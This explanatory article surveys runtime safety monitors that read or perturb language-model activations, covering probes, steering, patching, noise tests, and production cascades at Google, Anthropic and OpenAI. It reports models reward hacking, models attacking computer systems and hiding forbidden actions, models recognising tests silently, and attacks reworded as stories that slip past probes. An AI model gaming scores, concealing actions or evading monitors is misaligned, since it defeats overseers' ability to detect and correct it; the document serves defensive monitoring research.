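# Runtime safety monitors that perturb the model they are watching

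## Reading and changing a model's activations while it runs

A runtime safety monitor is software that checks a language model while the model serves users, rather than before release. Some monitors read only the request, or the answer so far, and classify it as safe or harmful. Others use the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes from the text at each layer. Whoever operates the model can copy these numbers in the middle of an answer, and can also overwrite them. A monitor that overwrites them changes the computation it is checking, sometimes to find out what the model is doing and sometimes to repair the answer. People disagree about whether such monitors belong in a product, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly the monitor changes and whose run it affects.

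### From prompt to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The list has a fixed length, from hundreds of numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one, and is a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer then computes a new list for each token, called an *activation*.

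Each layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering a model's internal parts, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling), where x is the activation that comes in:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

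x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each part adds its output to what it receives, and the running sum is the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and writes to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel between layers, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

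Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. This is convenient for a monitor, since a single reading at layer 20 captures the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. For the same reason, a vector added at layer 20 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

A model answers a request in two phases, described in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the serving engine vLLM. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first new token. In *decode*, it produces the rest one at a time, each with a fresh pass through all the layers. At every layer, attention needs two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which determines how much weight the token gets, and a value, which carries its content. The server computes these vectors once and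 stores them in the *key-value cache*. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the cache at roughly 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a single request with a 128K-token prompt.

Because of the cache, an intervention still affects later tokens after the monitor switches it off. Suppose a monitor adds a vector to one token's activation at layer 20 and then stops. From layer 21 upwards, that token's keys and values are computed from the altered activation and stored in the cache, where every later token attends to them. To undo the intervention, the server has to discard the affected entries and any text the model has since generated from them, then recompute.

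Servers also process many users' requests together in a batch, because loading a model's weights from memory takes time and each load can then serve the whole batch. Each user's activations are a few rows in a large shared table. Requests join and leave the batch after every step, so the assignment of rows to users changes, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes inside vLLM, has to work it out again each time. If the assignment is wrong, a read-only monitor scores the wrong user's request, and a monitor that modifies activations changes another user's answer.

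Code meant to read "the activation at layer 20" can capture the wrong quantity. For Llama-type models, vLLM postpones one of each layer's two additions to the residual stream until the next layer, for speed. Khatri notes that a naive attempt to copy the residual stream there captures only the feed-forward output. A probe trained on the full residual stream would then be given the wrong input.

### Five operations on a small vector

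Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show what a monitor can do to them. Let the activation be h = (3, 1, 0) and let v = (0, 1, 0) be a direction that researchers have linked to some behaviour, say flattery. The dot product v·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 0×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. It measures how far h points along v. (This works as a measure of length because v is a unit vector, with length 1.)

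A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a score, s = w·h + b, where the weights w and offset b are fitted to labelled examples. The other four operations replace the activation h with a new one, h'. In the table, the probe uses w = v and b = −0.5. The last column gives its score on the activation after each operation.

| Operation | Formula | Values chosen here | Resulting activation | Probe score |
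|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | s = w·h + b | w = v, b = −0.5 | (3, 1, 0), unchanged | 0.5 |
| Steering towards v | h' = h + αv | α = 2 | (3, 3, 0) | 2.5 |
| Steering away from v | h' = h + αv | α = −2 | (3, −1, 0) | −1.5 |
| Ablation | h' = h − (v·h)v | v·h = 1 | (3, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| Patching | h' = h* | h* = (1, 4, 2) | (1, 4, 2) | 3.5 |
| Noise | h' = h + ε | ε = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) | (3.2, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.4 |

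*Steering* adds a chosen amount of v, set by the strength α, whatever the activation was before. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses notation that places the addition at a particular layer and position in the text, so a full description of a steering intervention has to give the vector, strength, layer and positions. According to Zhang and colleagues, a common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not.

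*Ablation* removes exactly the amount of v that h contains. Steering with α = −1 would have given the same result here, (3, 0, 0), but only because h contained one unit of v. If h were (3, 5, 0), steering with α = −1 would leave (3, 4, 0), while ablation would still leave (3, 0, 0). If h were (3, 0, 0), with no flattery in it, ablation would do nothing, while steering would produce (3, −1, 0), changing an activation that had nothing wrong with it. This is one reason to put steering behind a *gate*, a rule for deciding, usually from a probe score, whether to apply it. After ablation, the probe in the table returns −0.5 for every input, so a monitor that reads and ablates the same direction has to read first.

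*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include replacing a component's entire output with zeros or with its average over a dataset.

*Patching* replaces the activation with one saved from another run, h*, so it can change every entry, including those unrelated to v. *Noise* adds a random vector ε, and repeated runs with different draws show how easily the output changes.

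*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used three of these operations on a single direction in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. A probe on the residual stream distinguished two modes of response before the model had written anything, with 0.87 cross-validated accuracy. Adding the direction raised the behaviour from 0% of responses to 86%. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no such effect, which is evidence that the size of the change alone did not cause the drop.

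*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests on a Qwen and a Llama model that suggest steering and patching are not interchangeable, although both change activations. Patching in the target activation after every remaining layer made the models choose the target answer on all 64 evaluation prompts in each setting. Steering also had an effect, but in Qwen a vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the right one (0.665 against 0.544 on a normalised scale). In Llama the effect did depend on using the right vector, but even there the evidence did not show that steering recreated the activation the model would have reached by itself. Successfully steering a model is therefore rather weak evidence about what it was computing beforehand.

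### What the change is for, and which run it touches

Zhang and colleagues remark that researchers use the same operations both to diagnose models and to control them. For diagnosis, Cirillo and colleagues took a network that classifies sounds, saved an activation from an early component while it processed a vacuum cleaner, and patched it into a run on the sound of rain. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. They induced this error to test the component, and it showed that the component carries the information that decides the label. Zhang and colleagues also describe a well-known experiment by Meng and colleagues that uses noise for diagnosis. The experimenters add random noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restore clean activations piece by piece to see which of them bring the answer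 back.

An *active test* is a change to a running model's activations, made to learn from how the output responds. Probes cannot show how activations affect the output, because they may detect information that is present in an activation but not used in the answer. A correction also changes activations, but its purpose is to produce the altered output.

Whether a user gets a different answer depends on where the change happens as well as its purpose. An operator can make the change in one of three places.

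A *read-only monitor* does not change the activations. It can still affect what the user receives, since its alarm may block the request or send it elsewhere. In Khatri's library, the only action a probe can take is to abort the request.

The operator can instead make the change in a *forked copy*, a second run that starts from the same saved state as the user's run and that the user never sees. The key-value cache makes this practical. Kwon and colleagues designed vLLM so that several continuations of one prompt can share the prompt's cache. Li and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, copy-on-write, in which the runs share memory until one needs to write something different and the server makes a separate copy.

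A fork that perturbs only new tokens can use the shared cache unchanged. Perturbing the prompt is harder, because the cache holds keys and values but not the residual stream they came from. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) solves this for a model called Ouro by saving the residual stream at the chosen layer during the shared prefill, adding the perturbation there and recomputing only what comes after. The output matched a full recomputation bit for bit, and the method avoided between 13% and 88% of each branch's layer computations during prefill. Forks are easy to get wrong, though, and *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which uses a fork to audit the safety of a model that handles images and text, lists errors that produce plausible but false numbers, such as restarting the count of token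 positions at the fork.

A fork leaves the user's run almost untouched. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) run a safety checker as an extra row beside the user's row. They point out that an extra row can change the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and therefore how the user's scores are rounded. They wrote their own low-level code to prevent this, and in their tests the user's row was bit-identical with and without the checker, apart from rounding introduced by an optional compilation step. On an ordinary server, the difference could change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but so could another customer's request in the same batch, so it is hard to count this against forks in particular.

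Finally, the operator can make a *live intervention*, which changes activations in the same run that produces the user's answer. The table shows both purposes for each of the three placements.

| | Read only | Change a forked copy | Change the user's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To learn something** | Text of the answer stays the same; an alarm may block or reroute it | Answer stays the same, rounding aside, unless the operator acts on the result | Can alter the answer, though nobody intends it to |
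| **To correct the answer** | Not possible by reading alone; the operator can only stop the answer or replace it | Not possible while the copy stays hidden; the operator can rehearse a correction there | Alters the answer by design |

Altered activations affect the text a user reads only in the right-hand column. The approach in the upper cell of that column is the hardest to defend at first sight, because the user bears the risk of a test that could often have given the same result on a hidden copy. But running a hidden copy takes extra memory and computation.

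People who agree on all of this still disagree on several questions. One is how much computation and delay a monitor adds. Cirillo and colleagues note that patching takes a separate run for every component tested, and in a shared batch a slow monitor can also delay other people's requests. Another is how much the model's answers change, and whether they change only as intended. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahsan and colleagues in which patching a "male" representation into a model's processing of a patient changed "Ms." to "Mr." in the text and also changed the assessed risk of depression from yes to no. For an operator who wanted to change only the title, the second effect would be a *collateral change*. A related worry is the *observer effect*, in which monitoring itself changes how the model behaves.

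The third matter in dispute is disclosure. Khatri recommends that operators tell people what they monitor even when the software only reads activations. How much more operators owe a user whose answer they have altered is an open question. The last dispute is about what to record. An *intervention record* holds the facts needed to know what a monitor changed in a run, why, and how to reproduce it, but keeping those facts can conflict with users' privacy. The logs in Khatri's library keep an activation's shape and number format but not its contents. This protects users, but an investigator would be unable to rebuild an activation that a monitor had overwritten.

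## The case for monitors that only read

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built monitors that read a model's activations without changing them. One reason is that a probe needs little extra computation, because the model already computes its activations to answer a request, whereas a second language model reading the same request has to process it from scratch. Another is that a probe's mistakes are false alarms and missed attacks, which the operator can count on recorded traffic before connecting the alarm to anything, while a mistake by a monitor that changes activations can affect a user's answer.

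### How Google trained a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

Training starts with prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The team ran each prompt through the language model and saved every token's activation at one layer near the middle. The simplest probe computes a score for each token and averages over all n tokens:

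score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability p that the prompt is an attack. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for a real attack and −log(1 − p) for a harmless prompt. For a real attack, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The language model's own weights do not change.

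Averaging works badly on long prompts. If an attack takes up 20 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, most of them ordinary code, its scores hardly move the mean. In Google's tests, the averaging probe missed 99.13% of attacks placed in long prompts. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead causes false alarms, because among so many tokens some harmless one is likely to score high. One probe of that type missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. The design the team chose for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then keeps the highest window. It missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.23% of the harmless ones, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

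A monitor also needs a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack counts 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security counts 2. The first weight is so large because real attacks are very rare. By this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% on the test data, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. These figures support the claim that a very cheap probe comes close to a capable language model, though the error bars are wide. That is weaker than the paper's claim elsewhere that its probes are better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

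### Sending the doubtful cases to a costlier model

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 78 would be genuine.

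The usual remedy is a *cascade*, in which the probe scores every request and a more expensive model reviews a small fraction of them. Google's version has two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. One cascade did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost.

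Anthropic reached a similar design by starting with language models and then replacing part of their work with a probe. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that screened prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to write requests whose answers looked harmless on their own. The single classifier was harder to fool but used about 50% more computation.

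The next version put a smaller language model in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The small model still had to screen every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. A probe can do that first pass with almost no extra compute. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, since the two pick up partly different signals. This system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier.

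Anthropic's probe is harder to train because it has to work while the answer is still being generated. The labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe must produce a score at each token, often before anything harmful has appeared. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole answer flagged, and use a loss that gives most weight to the tokens that matter for the label.

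The team measured the result in a *shadow deployment*, running the new system on real traffic without letting it act. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 5 exchanges in 10,000, compared with the 38 in 10,000 that the old system had refused. With a monitor that only reads, an operator can use this kind of trial to learn the false-alarm rate on real traffic without affecting users or running the model a second time. To test a change to activations without affecting users, the operator would have to generate a second, hidden answer to each request.

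Both designs share a weakness: a better model can review the probe's false alarms and make them harmless, but nobody reviews what the probe lets through. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%. A cascade catches an attack the probe missed only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain band. The researchers concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

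Anthropic's results against attackers look better. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, its testers found no single technique that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But that is a demanding goal for an attacker, and a technique that got only a few of the answers would not have met it. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

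### Signals that the text does not show

The argument for probes so far is that they can replace a monitor that reads text while using less compute. A separate argument is that activations can contain information that the text lacks.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for misaligned and unauthorised behaviour. The system starts with activation probes, called Layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The order suggests that starting with probes saves compute, as it does in the cascades. Google's probe looks for bad requests from users, whereas OpenAI's system looks for bad behaviour by the model itself.

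Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes for *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting the way it is scored, for instance by copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to solve the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports the behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to compute a direction that accompanies reward hacking, with the same difference of averages that commonly produces steering vectors. Their probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed.

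Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method, describes the probes as efficient enough for real-time use at scale. It calls the alternative, having a second language model judge every run, slow and prohibitively expensive. That second claim is plausible given the volume of text involved. Anthropic's investigation of its recent cybersecurity incidents, which Goodfire cites, covered 481 million transcripts.

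Anthropic's interpretability team gave this kind of monitoring more priority during 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted from mainly seeking a full understanding of how neural networks work to research that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is a fear that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less and less as models do more of their computation without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

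The other reason relevant to monitoring is practical. After models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators needed to know why the models had done so, and the transcript alone may not show that.

A reading method has already detected something that a model did not write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, so the description has to carry much of what was in the activation. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. They supported the finding with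 independent methods, which matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward a true explanation.

### When the model changes and the probe does not

A probe is fitted to the activations of one model. Operators keep updating their models after release, and a probe may work less well after an update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens.

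Duan trained simple linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways. Some updates used *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Others used fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *QLoRA* does the same on top of a quantized model. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this came to 2,520 completed comparisons.

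The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes with a big drop | Probes left unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
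| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The task also mattered. Probes for private information had a big drop in 57.1% of comparisons, while probes for prompts that should be refused had one in only 7.9%. Median AUC loss also understates the damage to a working monitor. Across all the updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC. But operators set thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A degraded probe still returns a score for every request, so the operator may see no sign of the problem in its output.

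The damage seems easy to repair. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, which indicates that the information was still there but along a somewhat different direction. Realigning the activations, without any new labels, repaired all 111 stale cases in the repair test. Duan used small models and simpler probes than Google's, so the exact rates may not carry over to a large commercial system, but the need to check every probe after fine-tuning probably does. This check is easy for a company that controls its own updates and harder for one that lets customers fine-tune the model. A monitor that reads only text avoids this particular problem because it does not depend on the model's internal directions.

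### What an alarm does to a user

A monitor that alters no activations can still change every word the user reads if its alarm sends the request to a different model. The alarm threshold determines which users are affected by errors. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of harmless short questions about security, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts, and 11.48% of longer harmless conversations about security. Many such questions come from people who defend computer systems or are learning to. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on these questions acceptable, and gave them one twenty-fifth the weight of a false alarm on ordinary traffic. That may be reasonable, but it is a decision about how to treat users, and the same decision would arise if the classifier read text instead of activations.

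With agents, a false alarm can lose the user more than one answer. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a cascade of probes to predict when an agent will fail at its task, and aborts the run early to save computation. If the prediction is wrong, the user loses a task that would have succeeded. The operator's main calculation omits that loss and compares the tokens saved per run with the overhead of monitoring and the one-time effort of collecting complete, labelled runs. Certifying the monitor requires further successful runs, which can be hard to collect when the agent often fails. If it succeeds one time in five, collecting 100 successes takes about 500 attempts.

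These harms are at least fairly easy to count. The operator can log each refusal or abort, review a sample, and adjust the threshold. A user who gets a refusal also knows something has happened, though perhaps not why.

### Information that the model may not use

The most serious objection to relying on probes is that the model may not use the information they detect. In the earlier example of the activation (3, 1, 0), the later layers might compute the answer from the first entry only. If the first and second entries rise and fall together in all the training examples, a probe that reads only the second can classify every example correctly. Setting the second entry to zero would change the probe's score but not the answer. A new kind of input that raised only the first entry would change the answer, and the probe would miss it. More training examples of the same kind would not reveal the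 problem, because the two entries would rise and fall together in those too.

For some monitors, it hardly matters whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Google wants to know whether a request to Gemini is an attack, and it can measure the probe's accuracy against labels without knowing whether Gemini uses the same information when it answers. The distinction becomes important when an operator wants to draw a conclusion about the model, for example that it cheated deliberately, or that it behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

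Goodfire checked whether its signal is a real concept in the model or a spurious correlation by finding the passages of internet text that activate the direction most strongly. One described processors designed to do well in speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another described a program that hid information in its images to cheat. Since the probe's training examples were simple pieces of code, these passages are good evidence that the direction has to do with gaming a measure. They are weaker evidence about why the direction is active, which could be because the model is about to cheat or because the task makes cheating an obvious possibility.

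Preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. They report that the connections between a feature (a pattern of activation that researchers can link to a concept) and later parts of the network predict whether steering that feature will change the model's behaviour. If so, finding a feature in the activations is not enough to show that it affects the answer, and one also has to look at what the later layers do with it.

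Lindsey's reasons for looking inside the model are consistent with this. They support having access to activations, which an active test, such as Jalal-Kamali's ablation in Llama 3.3 70B, needs as much as a probe does.

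## The case for disturbing a model to test it

An active test can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose the later layers compute the score for "yes" as twice the first entry of the example activation (3, 1, 0), which gives 6. Setting the second entry to zero leaves the score at 6, while setting the first to zero lowers it to 0. These two changes show which entry the answer depends on, even if the entries rise and fall together in every example.

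The main argument for active tests is that learning what a mechanism does requires changing its input and observing its output. Editing activations directly allows changes that rewording the prompt does not, because, as Ren, Luo and Li (2026) point out in *APEX*, a new input can change the activations only in ways that the earlier layers allow. If those layers always raise the first two entries of the activation vector together, no rewording will separate them, but a direct edit will. Their experiments used image classifiers, but the argument applies to any layered network. It also explains why active tests can cause trouble, since separating the two entries puts the model in a state that no prompt would have produced.

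### Ten noisy answers to one question

Language models sometimes give plausible but wrong answers, known as hallucinations. One way to detect them is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. The answers can differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

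Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, argue that this randomness captures only part of the uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the data, since a sentence can continue in many ways. The rest comes from limited training, because many slightly different models would have fitted the same training data and might disagree about this question. Nobody can train all those models, so the team imitates them by adding small random amounts to activations, which has nearly the same effect as changing some of the model's parameters.

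Their case study used Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For each problem, the method has four steps:

1. Draw a noise vector in which every entry is a random number between 0 and 0.07.
2. Generate an answer. At every token, add the noise vector to the feed-forward activations in layers 20 to 32, then pick the token at temperature 0.5.
3. Repeat with a fresh noise vector until there are ten answers.
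4. Extract the final result from each answer and compute how much the results disagree.

Within one answer, all the chosen layers get the same noise vector. Separate vectors for each layer could partly cancel out in the residual stream.

The measure of disagreement is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers that give the first distinct result, p₂ the share that give the second, and so on. For free-text answers, the software groups those that mean the same thing before computing these shares. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. Suppose two of three answers are 3 and one is 4. With base-10 logarithms, H = −(0.67 log 0.67 + 0.33 log 0.33), or about 0.28. H would be 0 if all three answers agreed and about 0.48 if they all differed. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a suspected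 hallucination.

On GSM8K, the noise raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.761. The AUC here is the chance that a problem the model gets wrong has a higher score than one it gets right. The comparison method also used ten answers, so the gain did not come from extra sampling. The noise did not reduce accuracy, since the most common of the ten answers was right on 24.1% of problems with noise and 23.6% without it. The team then tested six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of questions.

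| Questions | Smallest gain in AUC | Largest gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more on GSM8K and CSQA than on TriviaQA because the models reason in steps on the first two sets, which lets uncertainty build up, but answer the TriviaQA questions directly. They also tried shuffling the worked examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, shuffling did not help (an AUC of 0.761, against 0.765 for ordinary sampling), while adding noise inside the model raised the AUC to 0.827. On the other two sets, shuffling gave most of the improvement that noise gave.

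Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is true. A model that has firmly learned a false statement may repeat it in all ten answers, which would give a score of 0.

### Deceptive answers are easier to overturn

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, used noise to compare two kinds of answer. They gave six open models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

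In the reasoning condition, the researchers added random noise at one layer for every new token. The noise was 2% of the length of the last token's vector, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. On both sets of dilemmas, the noise reversed deceptive answers significantly more often than honest ones.

When the models answered immediately, the same amount of noise made a significant difference only for Gemma 3 12B, and only on one of the two sets. The researchers think this is because noise acts once on an immediate answer but accumulates over up to 512 tokens of reasoning. If they are right, this kind of monitor would be of little use on short answers.

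In a related experiment, the team took the final activations from two runs that had ended in the same recommendation and moved from one to the other in small steps. At each step, they checked whether the model still gave that recommendation a probability above 50%. The table shows the share of paths on which the probability stayed above 50% at every step, first without noise and then with noise about as large as the activations.

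| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller or more broken-up regions in activation space. The figures for Olmo and the larger Gemma fit this conclusion well. In the two 4B models, the gap appears only with noise and is about four percentage points or less.

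A "deceptive" answer in these experiments is advice to deceive somebody else, not a lie to the model's own user, so it would be a mistake to treat the method as a lie detector. Rewording the dilemma or rerunning the model also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones, so an operator could get a similar signal without changing any activations.

The study gives a reason not to rely on the written reasoning alone. Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 3 27B's written reasoning, cut off before the decision, and tried to predict the outcome. It was right about 97% of the time when the reasoning led to honest advice, but only about 53% of the time when it led to deceptive advice, which is little better than guessing.

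### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

If a model's reasoning does not reveal its decision, perhaps the model does not use that reasoning to decide. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested this with patching in *Bypassing the Rationale*. They ran each model on a question with and without reasoning steps in the prompt. They then replaced the reasoning tokens' activations at one layer with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the patch should lower that log-probability a lot.

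Any patch can do some damage, though, whether or not the patched tokens matter. The team therefore used a placebo, the same kind of patch on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, averaged over several draws. Apart from some safeguards against very small numbers, their index is:

index = (reasoning drop − placebo drop) / (reasoning drop + placebo drop)

Negative values count as 0. If the reasoning patch lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the placebo lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If both lower it by 0.6, the index is 0. Without the placebo, a tester would have taken that drop as good evidence that the reasoning mattered.

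The index, averaged over all layers, was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set that requires several steps of inference. It was 0.007 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training for reasoning, and 0 for Qwen3-4B. On 20 mathematics problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older model, ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.87 on another.

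The study is more useful as an example of how to design such a test than as evidence about how current models reason. The models processed reasoning steps supplied by the datasets instead of generating their own. A further test used ten questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and found an index near 0 almost everywhere. But those prompts contained no reasoning beyond the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the answers had almost no reasoning to depend on. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also acknowledge that a low index does not prove that the model ignored the reasoning, because attention may have copied its content to other tokens at an earlier layer.

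### Models that differ only when pushed

An active test can also compare whole models before release. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) made a deliberately fragile version of each of three small open models. The altered models complied with direct harmful requests no more often than the originals did, and a probe trained on the originals gave both versions almost identical scores.

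The team then searched for a small change to the activations at one middle layer that would make each model comply with harmful requests. The search succeeded on 3% of requests for the original Gemma 2 2B and 54% for the altered version, compared with 9% and 86% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 48% and 82% for Qwen 2.5 3B. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12%, so the altered models were sensitive to particular directions, not to disturbance in general.

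This is good evidence that an active test can find a difference that both the outputs and a probe have missed, but it doesn't show that such models are common, since the researchers built them to prove the point. They also ran the audit on four released models with safety training, and none showed a large weakness. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of weakness, complying with 16 of 60 requests under a small push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 under a random push.

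Testing a model by editing its activations may be useful even when a company keeps the model on its own servers and users can only type text. Jiang and colleagues provide limited evidence for this from one comparison, between Llama and an altered version that was more vulnerable to changed activations. The altered version was also more vulnerable to text. An automated attack that changed only the prompt succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the altered model, compared with 16% for the original.

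### A state the model would not reach by itself

A tester who disturbs a model measures the disturbed model, so the result applies to the model's normal behaviour only if the disturbance has not replaced that behaviour.

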